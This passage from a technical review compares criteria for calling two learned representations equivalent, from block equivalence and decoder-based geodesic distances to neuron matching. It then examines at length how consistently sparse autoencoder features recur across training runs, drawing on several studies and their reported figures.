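Nelson and colleagues found that a rigid alignment was nearly as good as a general linear one for language models but much worse for masked autoencoders. It therefore makes sense to report scores for both, because the gap between the scores shows how much the runs differ in scale.

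### Curved scales and blocks of latents

Suppose one run records the side length of a square and another records its area. Coordinatewise equivalence counts these latents as the same, while permutation equivalence does not. Coordinatewise equivalence is enough if we only want to know what each latent tracks, but results that involve adding or averaging latents can still differ between the runs. Averaging the latents for squares with sides 2 and 4 gives a side of 3 in the first run. In the second run, it gives an area of 10, the average of 4 and 16, which corresponds to a side of about 3.16.

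Block equivalence is looser still. It divides the latents into groups and requires each group in one run to be an invertible function of the matching group in the other:

$$f_B(x) = g_B\big(f'_B(x)\big) \quad\text{for every block } B$$

Latents may mix in any way within a block but not between blocks. Under this criterion, the two runs that stored an object's orientation as a sine and cosine, measured from different zero points, are equivalent. The criterion reduces to coordinatewise equivalence if every block contains one latent, and it allows any invertible map if one block contains all the latents.

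*What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where blocks are a natural choice. The task is to predict how a cell's gene activity changes when an experimenter disrupts certain genes. Most theorems about recovering individual causal latents require data in which every latent has been perturbed, but one widely used dataset has only about 284 perturbations for 19,264 measured genes, and most of the cell's activity stays the same throughout.

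Their model, a VAE, therefore has one block of latents for the background activity and another for the response to the perturbation. Training encourages the background latents of perturbed and unperturbed cells to match. To predict the effect of an unseen combination of perturbations, the model takes the background block from an unperturbed cell, generates the response block for the new combination, and decodes the two together.

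Mixing the latents within the background block would not affect these predictions, because the decoder could undo it. But it would matter to a biologist who wanted to interpret a single background latent. Block equivalence would also be too weak for the response block, where Jiang and colleagues want to learn which latents cause which.

### Distances instead of coordinates

Many people use latent representations only to see which points lie close together, and never interpret the coordinates. In *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) describe two training runs on gene-activity data that found similar clusters of cells but placed them at different distances from each other. They prove that a different kind of distance is the same in every perfectly fitted run, even if the map between the runs' latents is curved.

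They use the decoder to define it. As the latents vary, the decoder's output moves over a surface in the space of possible data. To measure a path $\gamma$ between two latent points, we decode every point along it and measure the length of the decoded path:

$$\text{length}(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \Big\lVert \frac{d}{dt}\, g\big(\gamma(t)\big) \Big\rVert\, dt$$

The geodesic distance between two latent points is the length of the shortest path between them. A step along a path adds more length where the decoder's output changes faster.

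The proof uses Xi and Bloem-Reddy's map between the two runs' codes, $T = g_b^{-1} \circ g_a$. It turns a path $\gamma$ in the first run into a path $T(\gamma)$ in the second. Both decode to the same path on the surface, because $g_b(T(\gamma(t))) = g_a(\gamma(t))$, so they have the same length. The shortest paths therefore have the same length too.

For example, suppose a decoder with one latent between 0 and 1 traces half a circle of radius 1. Three data points, at the start, middle and end of the arc, have codes 0, 0.5 and 1. A second run uses the latent $z' = (z + z^2)/2$, so its codes for the same points are 0, 0.375 and 1. Only the first run places the middle code halfway between the other two, but the geodesic distance between neighbouring points is $\pi/2 \approx 1.57$ in both runs.

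The theorem needs neither labels nor a particular prior, and it doesn't change how anyone trains the model. It assumes that:

- the latent space is closed and bounded;
- the decoder is smooth and never maps two codes to the same output;
- a small step in any latent direction changes the output;
- all the decoders in the model cover the same surface.

Two perfectly fitted runs meet the last condition if their priors cover the whole latent space. The second condition is the hardest to meet because ordinary VAE decoders need not be injective.

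The theorem also covers angles, areas and volumes on the surface. It doesn't determine which latents are independent, because the surface has no preferred axes. Syrota and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their approach hard to apply to causal questions.

They also conclude that straight-line distances between latents are identifiable only if the surface is flat, meaning that one could unroll it without stretching. That is true if the straight-line distance has to equal the geodesic distance, but not in general. In the model of Xi and Bloem-Reddy (both co-authors of this paper) with a fixed prior for each label, the only remaining transformation is the identity, so straight-line distances are the same in every run, however curved the surface is.

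#### Tests on retrained models

Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models from different seeds on each of two datasets. For the same 100 pairs of test images, they computed the straight-line and geodesic distances in every model. They then divided the standard deviation of each distance across the models by its mean.

The MNIST model used three classes of digit, two latents and an injective decoder, so it met all the assumptions. The CelebA model, trained on photographs of celebrities' faces, was an ordinary VAE with 64 latents and a decoder that might not be injective. Geodesic distances varied less across runs on both datasets. The $t$-statistics for the difference were −8.64 and −22.33, which is strong evidence. The reported $p$-values are 1.00 only because the null hypothesis was that geodesic distances vary less.

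A distance can be stable without being useful. Syrota and colleagues note that a distance of 1 between any two different points would be perfectly stable but almost uninformative. The distance between two images' pixels also wouldn't vary between runs, because it is computed without a model.

Geodesic distance can be more informative than pixel distance. Suppose the white square is six pixels wide. Once it no longer overlaps its old position, the pixel distance stays at 8.5 however much further it moves. The geodesic distance keeps growing, from about 21 after six pixels to 42 after twelve.

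The result still depends on how we measure differences in the data. Changing the units of some measurements but not others would change the geodesic distances in every run. Syrota and colleagues argue that most data come with natural units and that stating the choice of measure makes an analysis more transparent. Geodesic distances are also slow to compute, because each one requires solving an optimisation problem.

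### When individual neurons matter

Ignoring a linear map requires both that the next layer can undo it, which is the usual argument, and that the layer computing the activations can produce the transformed version. If that layer ends in a ReLU, it usually can't, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, suggest that this may be why networks favour certain axes.

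*Convergent Learning* (2015) had already asked how closely two networks match if we may reorder the neurons of one. Khosla and Williams extend the comparison to networks of different sizes. Their soft-matching score is

$$s = \max_P \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\operatorname{corr}(x_i, y_j)$$

where $x_i$ and $y_j$ are the responses of individual neurons and the weights $P_{ij}$ are never negative. Each neuron has the same total weight as the others in its network, and each network's weights add up to 1. A neuron may divide its weight among several partners. If the networks are equally large, the score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one matching, which is the MCC without absolute values.

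The score includes every neuron, so unmatched neurons in the larger network lower it, whereas the MCC leaves them out. Khosla and Williams also define a related distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, so two networks that are both close to a third can't be far from each other.

To test whether the axes are arbitrary, they gradually rotated one network's activations towards a random set of axes. The score was highest for the original neurons and fell as the rotation increased, whereas it would have stayed roughly the same if the axes were arbitrary. This happened in early and late layers, and for pairs of networks that differed in random seed, architecture (ResNet20 and VGG16) or training data (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100).

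The test shows that the original axes are special, but it doesn't show that each neuron has a close partner. If every neuron responded more strongly to high-contrast images, all the neurons would correlate positively with each other. A random rotation would reverse the sign of that response in about half of them and lower the score, even if no two neurons matched in any other way. Comparing the best matching with a random matching of the original neurons would help distinguish close partners from this shared response to contrast.

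Chance is a less likely explanation. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) counts neurons that are each other's best match across two models. Shuffling one model's inputs reduced the count to roughly 20 to 100 and stopped it from growing systematically with model size. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, also report consistent axes between individual brains, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input.

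#### From affine alignment to matching axes

Yamins and Nayebi prove that affine alignment can sometimes force individual neurons to match. Let $z$ be the inputs to a layer's activation functions. A ReLU neuron makes the next layer's response bend where the neuron's input is zero, for example along the line $z_1 = 0$. If $z$ in a second network were a rotated copy of $z$ in the first, the next layer's responses would bend along different lines. An affine map can't move or remove a bend, so the next layers could not be affinely related.

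Suppose the inputs to two networks' activation functions are affinely related at two successive layers. Then the networks' axes in the earlier layer must match, up to scale, for the neurons that the task uses. The task uses a neuron if the data fall on both sides of the bend in its activation function and the neuron affects the next layer. If every network of the same design needs at least $m$ such neurons to perform the task equally well, and the layer has $d$ neurons, then at least a fraction $m/d$ of the axes match.

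Nobody has measured $m/d$ for a large network. Yamins and Nayebi expect it to be moderate or high for hard tasks, but they are guessing from layer widths and the continuing benefits of larger models. The theorem doesn't apply to the last layer of a softmax model, because no activation function acts on its individual coordinates afterwards. It also doesn't fix the axes of a Transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. In Transformer layers that contain ReLUs, the axes can still match.

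In one experiment, image classifiers trained from different seeds were close to linearly aligned before each activation function but much less so after it. ReLU would have preserved the alignment if the neurons had matched closely and had the same signs, so the drop suggests that many matched only loosely or had opposite signs. The published evidence for matching neurons is strong enough to reject the idea that the axes are arbitrary, but not to establish permutation equivalence.

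### Choosing a criterion

Two learned representations can both fit the data perfectly and still differ, in ways that depend on the model. Which of those differences matter depends on how the representations will be used. If the use requires closer agreement than the model guarantees, agreement between runs has to be measured rather than assumed.

| Criterion | What it ignores | What it preserves | Purpose it suits |
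|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation equivalence | Order, sign, units and zero point of the latents | What each latent tracks, and the relative sizes of steps along it | Labelling latents and measuring along them |
| Coordinatewise equivalence | The same, and the curvature of each latent's scale | What each latent tracks | Causal discovery and labelling without a scale |
| Block equivalence | Any invertible mixing within a block | The information in each block | Separating background from response |
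| Affine equivalence | Any invertible linear mixing and any offset | Straight lines and the best linear probes | Comparing softmax models and transferring probes |
| CKA | Rotations, reflections, offsets and overall scale | Relative distances, angles and dominant directions | Matching layers and comparing overall geometry |
| Geodesic distance | Any smooth, invertible change that the decoder can undo | Distances, angles and volumes on the decoder's surface | Comparing data points or clusters in a generative model |
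| Soft-matching score | Order, units and zero point of the neurons | The response pattern of each neuron, including its sign | Comparing hidden layers neuron by neuron |

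## Can the test be applied to sparse autoencoder features?

Researchers can apply the permutation test to sparse autoencoder features, but they have to change how they match the features. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data usually share some features but not all. The number they share depends heavily on the type of autoencoder, its size and the matching rule.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

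A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one, such as a finished language model. It rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a weighted sum of learned directions:

$$x \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i(x)\, d_i$$

The directions $d_i$, each of length 1, form the SAE's dictionary. The dictionary has far more directions than $x$ has coordinates, but almost all the weights $z_i(x)$ are zero for any one input. For example, an SAE for activations with 768 coordinates might have 16,384 directions and use 64 for each input. An encoder computes the weights. It is usually a single linear layer followed by a function that sets most values to zero. In a TopK SAE, this function keeps only the $k$ largest values. In a ReLU SAE, it sets negative values to zero, and training also penalises the sum of the weights (an L1 penalty).

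A feature is a direction together with its weights. People, or another language model, read the texts on which a feature is active and give it a label, such as "percent signs". They can also remove the feature from the activations (ablation) or add more of its direction (steering) and see how the model's output changes.

### Why labels need permutation equivalence

A label describes a single feature, so it carries over to another SAE only if that SAE has a matching feature. Suppose one SAE has a feature for French text, with weight $z_1$, and one for legal text, with weight $z_2$. An invertible linear map turns these weights into $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$. The first is active on all French text and all legal text, so neither label fits. Steering with it would make a text both more French and more legal. Joshi and colleagues show that recovering a representation only up to an invertible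 linear map is not enough to find directions that each change one concept, unless labelled examples are also available.

Comparing two SAEs' reconstructions would not help either, because any two SAEs that reconstruct $x$ well have nearly the same output, whatever features they use.

### How the test changes

A dictionary with more directions than dimensions has no inverse, so one vector can have many decompositions. In a plane with the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$, the vector $(1, 1)$ is the sum of the first two and also 1.41 times the third. If a decomposition may use only one direction, it must use the third. Without sparsity, we would have no reason to expect two runs to produce the same weights.

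Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, score two dictionaries with the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC):

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{|\langle d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}\rangle|}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d'_{\pi(i)}\rVert}$$

This measure is the MCC with the cosine of the angle between two directions in place of the correlation between two latents. It can be computed from the two decoders without any data. Chance matches raise the score a great deal in very few dimensions, but barely at realistic sizes. For 16,384 unrelated directions spread evenly over 768 dimensions, the best matches have a cosine of only about 0.16.

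One-to-one matching penalises features that split or merge. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes a feature for base64 text (binary data written as ordinary characters) that split into three features in a larger SAE, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. One-to-one matching can pair the original with only one of the three. Sometimes a feature in the larger SAE instead combines several from the smaller one.

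What counts as agreement then depends on the matching rule. Suppose one run merges two perpendicular directions of another run in equal parts. The merged direction has a cosine of 0.71 with each. Many researchers count a cosine of 0.7 or more as a match. At that threshold, both original features have a match if features can share a partner, but only one does if matching is one-to-one. If the run merges three perpendicular directions equally, each cosine is 0.58 and none of the three original features has a match.

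### How many features recur?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on a layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their random initial weights differed. They matched the features twice with the Hungarian algorithm, once by decoder direction and once by encoder vector. They called a feature shared if both matchings paired it with the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

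Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of a typical SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that some would stay unmatched no matter how many more SAEs they trained.

The unmatched features had worse explanations on average, but some were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the feature was active, compared with an average of 0.72. Yet the cosine similarity between this feature and its partner in the other run was only 0.10. A single SAE therefore misses features that a researcher would want to find.

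Song and colleagues were more optimistic after studying the same language model. They trained several types of SAE with 16,384 features on 500 million tokens, and TopK SAEs reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80 across three runs. Matched features with similar directions also had similar meanings. When a language model rated the similarity of their explanations from 1 to 10, pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.12 averaged 1.7. Song and colleagues argue that researchers should routinely report consistency and try to improve it, because otherwise they need new labels after every training run.

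### Why do the figures differ?

Much of the gap comes from how the two studies scored matches. A PW-MCC of 0.80 is an average cosine, so features that match poorly still add to it, whereas Paulo and Belrose counted only features that passed a threshold for both the encoder and the decoder. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) shows the difference between these two kinds of score within a single experiment. Its TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M had an average decoder cosine of 0.81, almost the same as Song and colleagues found. But the overlap between the features active on the same input, measured as the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either, was only 0.40. With 40 active features per run, that means about 23 of the 40 had an active partner.

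Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest PW-MCC, so 0.80 is an achievable value rather than a typical one. Paulo and Belrose used dictionaries twice as large and found that larger dictionaries share a smaller fraction of their features. But they also trained on 16 times as many tokens, and longer training raised the overlap.

The similarity between matched features also depends on how often they fire. In the TopK SAEs of Song and colleagues, the average cosine between matched features rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most frequent. An SAE with many rare features will therefore score lower even if its common features are stable.

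The type of SAE has a large effect on feature stability, but the same change of type doesn't always raise or always lower it. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and compared them with other types. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5% did.

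| Type of SAE | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |

Gerasimov and colleagues found that ReLU SAEs were the most stable but explained less of the variance. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs, but Song and colleagues found the reverse. Many features in Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs were almost never active, which lowered the average stability. Gerasimov and colleagues used an extra training term to revive inactive features, which may explain the disagreement.

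Allowing more active features (a larger $k$) made TopK SAEs less stable. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a stronger version of this trend, with about 64% of features stable at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and almost none at $k = 256$.

#### One direction, many decompositions

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) explains part of the effect of the L1 penalty. In many language models, a few activations are so large that most of the variance lies along a single direction $v$. One SAE may learn $v$ as a feature. Another may learn $0.71v + 0.71u$ and $0.71v - 0.71u$, where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $v$, and use both together so that the parts along $u$ cancel. Both SAEs reconstruct $v$ perfectly. TopK training favors neither solution as long as the SAE has features to spare. An L1 penalty favors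 the first, because its feature activations sum to 1, compared with 1.41 for the second.

Since $u$ is arbitrary, each run can end up with a different one. Delisle and Tan ranked the features of GPT-2 SAEs by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed each feature. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Adding an L1 penalty to the TopK SAE raised the share of top features with a match from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction.

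This problem affects only about 1% of features. Removing the dominant direction before training made the top features much more consistent, but only 44% to 68% of features in the whole dictionary had a match, depending on the language model.

#### Shared subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar ambiguity among ordinary unstable features, which differed between runs but together spanned largely the same subspace. In a simulation, they placed 80 true features in general positions in 32 dimensions and another 20 in a single plane. Different runs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a learned feature for the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time. For such features, something like block equivalence may hold even though permutation equivalence fails.

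More training did not remove the problem. In their main setting, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

#### Shared starting points

High consistency can also be an artefact of the experiment. Archetypal SAEs, which restrict each direction to a mixture of data points, had a reputation for stability. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) traces that stability to their initial weights, which were the same in every run. An ordinary TopK SAE that started from the same weights was even more stable. A test of agreement between runs therefore has to vary the initial weights.

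### Do matched features have the same effect?

Two features can point in the same direction and still be active on different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tests how much this matters by removing a feature from an image model and separately removing its partner from another SAE. The pair passes if the squared difference between the two changes in the model's output is at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

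In three settings with different models, layers or dictionary sizes, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. In the worst setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with cosines above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder still failed. No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners, so the passes were not due to chance.

Li also tried replacing a feature with a combination of features from the other SAE, which should help if the other SAE had split that feature into several. This hardly changed the number of passes. For pairs with low cosines, even a fitted combination of all the features in the other SAE almost never worked. Splitting therefore explains few of the failures in these image models.

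### When does theory guarantee a match?

Song and colleagues apply an older theorem about sparse dictionaries that satisfy the spark condition, meaning that no two different sets of weights with at most $k$ non-zero entries produce the same vector. If two such dictionaries exactly reproduce the same sufficiently varied data, with at most $k$ active features per input, they are the same except for the order and scale of their features. Sparsity has the same effect here as it did for sensors that each depend on few latents.

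The theorem's guarantee is for a set of $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ examples, where $m$ is the number of features and $k$ is the number active at a time. For 16 features with three active, that is 940,800 examples. Song and colleagues simulated this case with only 50,000 examples in eight dimensions, and TopK SAEs still recovered the true directions with a score of 0.97. ReLU SAEs scored 0.63, close to the roughly 0.6 that two unrelated sets of 16 directions in eight dimensions would score. For 16,384 features with 64 active, the required number of examples has more than 360 digits, so the theorem explains why consistency is possible but can't guarantee it for a real SAE.

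Agreement between runs also weakens when SAEs have more features than the data. In another simulation, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on data with 80 true features. The true features had close matches among the learned ones, with a score of 0.95, but two runs scored only 0.77 with each other because they used the spare features differently.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, allow the dictionary's size to vary. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ out of $M$ true directions, and that every combination of $K$ directions occurs. Any smaller dictionary that reproduces all the activations must then use at least $2K$ directions for some input. A dictionary of the same size with the same limit $K$ must be the true one, except for the order of its directions. No dictionary of any size can reproduce all the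 activations with fewer than $K$ directions per input. But the theorem does not cover larger dictionaries that may use $K$ or more directions per input, such as those in the simulation above.

They also prove that SAEs too small to hold every true feature should still learn the most common ones. Many features of a small SAE should therefore reappear in larger ones. On two models that turn texts into vectors, about 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in all five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072. Peng and colleagues see this as evidence that features are more stable than most researchers believe.

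#### Stable directions and unstable weights

The uniqueness theorem that Song and colleagues apply and the one by Peng and colleagues both assume exact reconstruction, which real SAEs don't achieve. Nelson and colleagues prove an approximate version. If two SAEs reconstruct almost every input with small error, the active features are varied enough, and the directions active on any two inputs are nearly perpendicular, then the SAEs' directions and weights approximately match, up to order and sign. They also prove that a stable dictionary is not enough by itself, because for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different features.

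They redesigned the SAE to better meet these conditions. The new version allows negative weights, uses a penalty to keep co-active directions nearly perpendicular, and refines the encoder's output in five steps. The next table gives the average agreement between runs.

| Data | Type of SAE | Decoder cosine | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Simulated | Redesigned, five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 |
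| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK with negative weights allowed | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Pythia-160M | Redesigned, five-step encoder | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The simulation favoured the new design because the true weights were often negative, which an ordinary TopK SAE can't represent. On real activations, the full design reconstructed best but was slightly less consistent than TopK. Nelson and colleagues attribute the lower consistency to the optimisation. Allowing negative weights without the design's other changes was better for consistency.

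### Learning from differences

Joshi and colleagues avoid the problem of too many features by changing the data. Their sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) takes the difference between the activations for two texts. Two descriptions of picture frames might differ in colour and texture but not in shape, so the concept of shape drops out. If the activations are a linear function $Ac$ of the concepts $c$, the difference is

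$$\tilde x - x = A_V\,(\tilde c_V - c_V)$$

where $V$ contains only the concepts that can change within a pair. A language model may represent far more concepts than its activations have coordinates, but $V$ can be small enough for $A_V$ to have an inverse on its range.

With perfect reconstruction and sufficiently varied differences, the SSAE recovers the changes up to an invertible linear map. A sparsity constraint narrows this map to a permutation and rescaling. Suppose there are two concepts and each pair of texts changes only one of them. Each true difference has one non-zero entry. Rotating the differences by 30 degrees gives each of them two non-zero entries, so a model limited to an average of one can't rotate them. The proof requires that, for any two concepts, some pairs of texts change one without the other, but the concepts may still be correlated.

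Joshi and colleagues tested this on the final layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, using the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) to compare the learned features with labelled concepts. Gemma Scope is a published collection of sparse autoencoders. The linear probe was trained on the labels.

| Data | SSAE | TopK SAE | Gemma Scope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One concept (language) | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
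| Two concepts | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The result for correlated concepts is the strongest support for the theory. The first row barely tests it, since a single varying concept can't be mixed with another. On refusal, the SSAEs' advantage over Gemma Scope is smaller than the variation between SSAE runs. The SSAEs also had as many features as the activations had coordinates, whereas the theorem requires exactly one feature per varying concept. Extra features can inflate MCC, as *Who Guards the Guardians?* showed. Joshi and colleagues do not claim that SSAEs are better than SAEs in general.

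### Are unstable features still useful?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a list of the features the model "truly" uses. Several divisions could be useful, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect this. Many concepts vary continuously along a curve or surface, and an SAE can cover it with features that are each active on one small region. Two runs could divide the same curve into different regions and describe it equally well. In that case, it makes more sense to compare groups of features than single features.

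Some conclusions may also hold when the dictionary changes. *PhysSAE* (2026) applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations. Different SAEs of the same network had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, yet a measure of how few features carry the network's causal effects was stable across retrained networks. A more direct test would compare that measure across SAEs of one network.

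Song and colleagues reply that even a pragmatic description is more useful if its parts are stable, and that nobody can check an explanation whose terms change with every run. Clear explanations are not enough, because SAEs can produce them where there is little to explain. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, many features still received high interpretability scores, but few recurred across runs. Agreement between runs can therefore expose failures that these scores miss. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026), SAEs with partly random components scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

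However, unstable features are not all noise. In the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, they were mostly rare features for word fragments or punctuation, and removing them did much less damage than removing stable ones. Delisle and Tan found an exception at the very top of the importance ranking, where people often choose features to study.

How much instability matters depends on the claim. If ablating a feature changes a model's answers, that effect is a fact about the model even if no other SAE contains the feature. A claim that the feature is the model's own unit of computation needs more support, and the feature should at least recur across training runs. The claim that a model lacks a concept because an SAE has no feature for it is weaker still, since an SAE trained with another seed might have one. Some researchers hope to list all of a model's features to verify that it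 will never lie, and a single SAE is clearly not enough for that.
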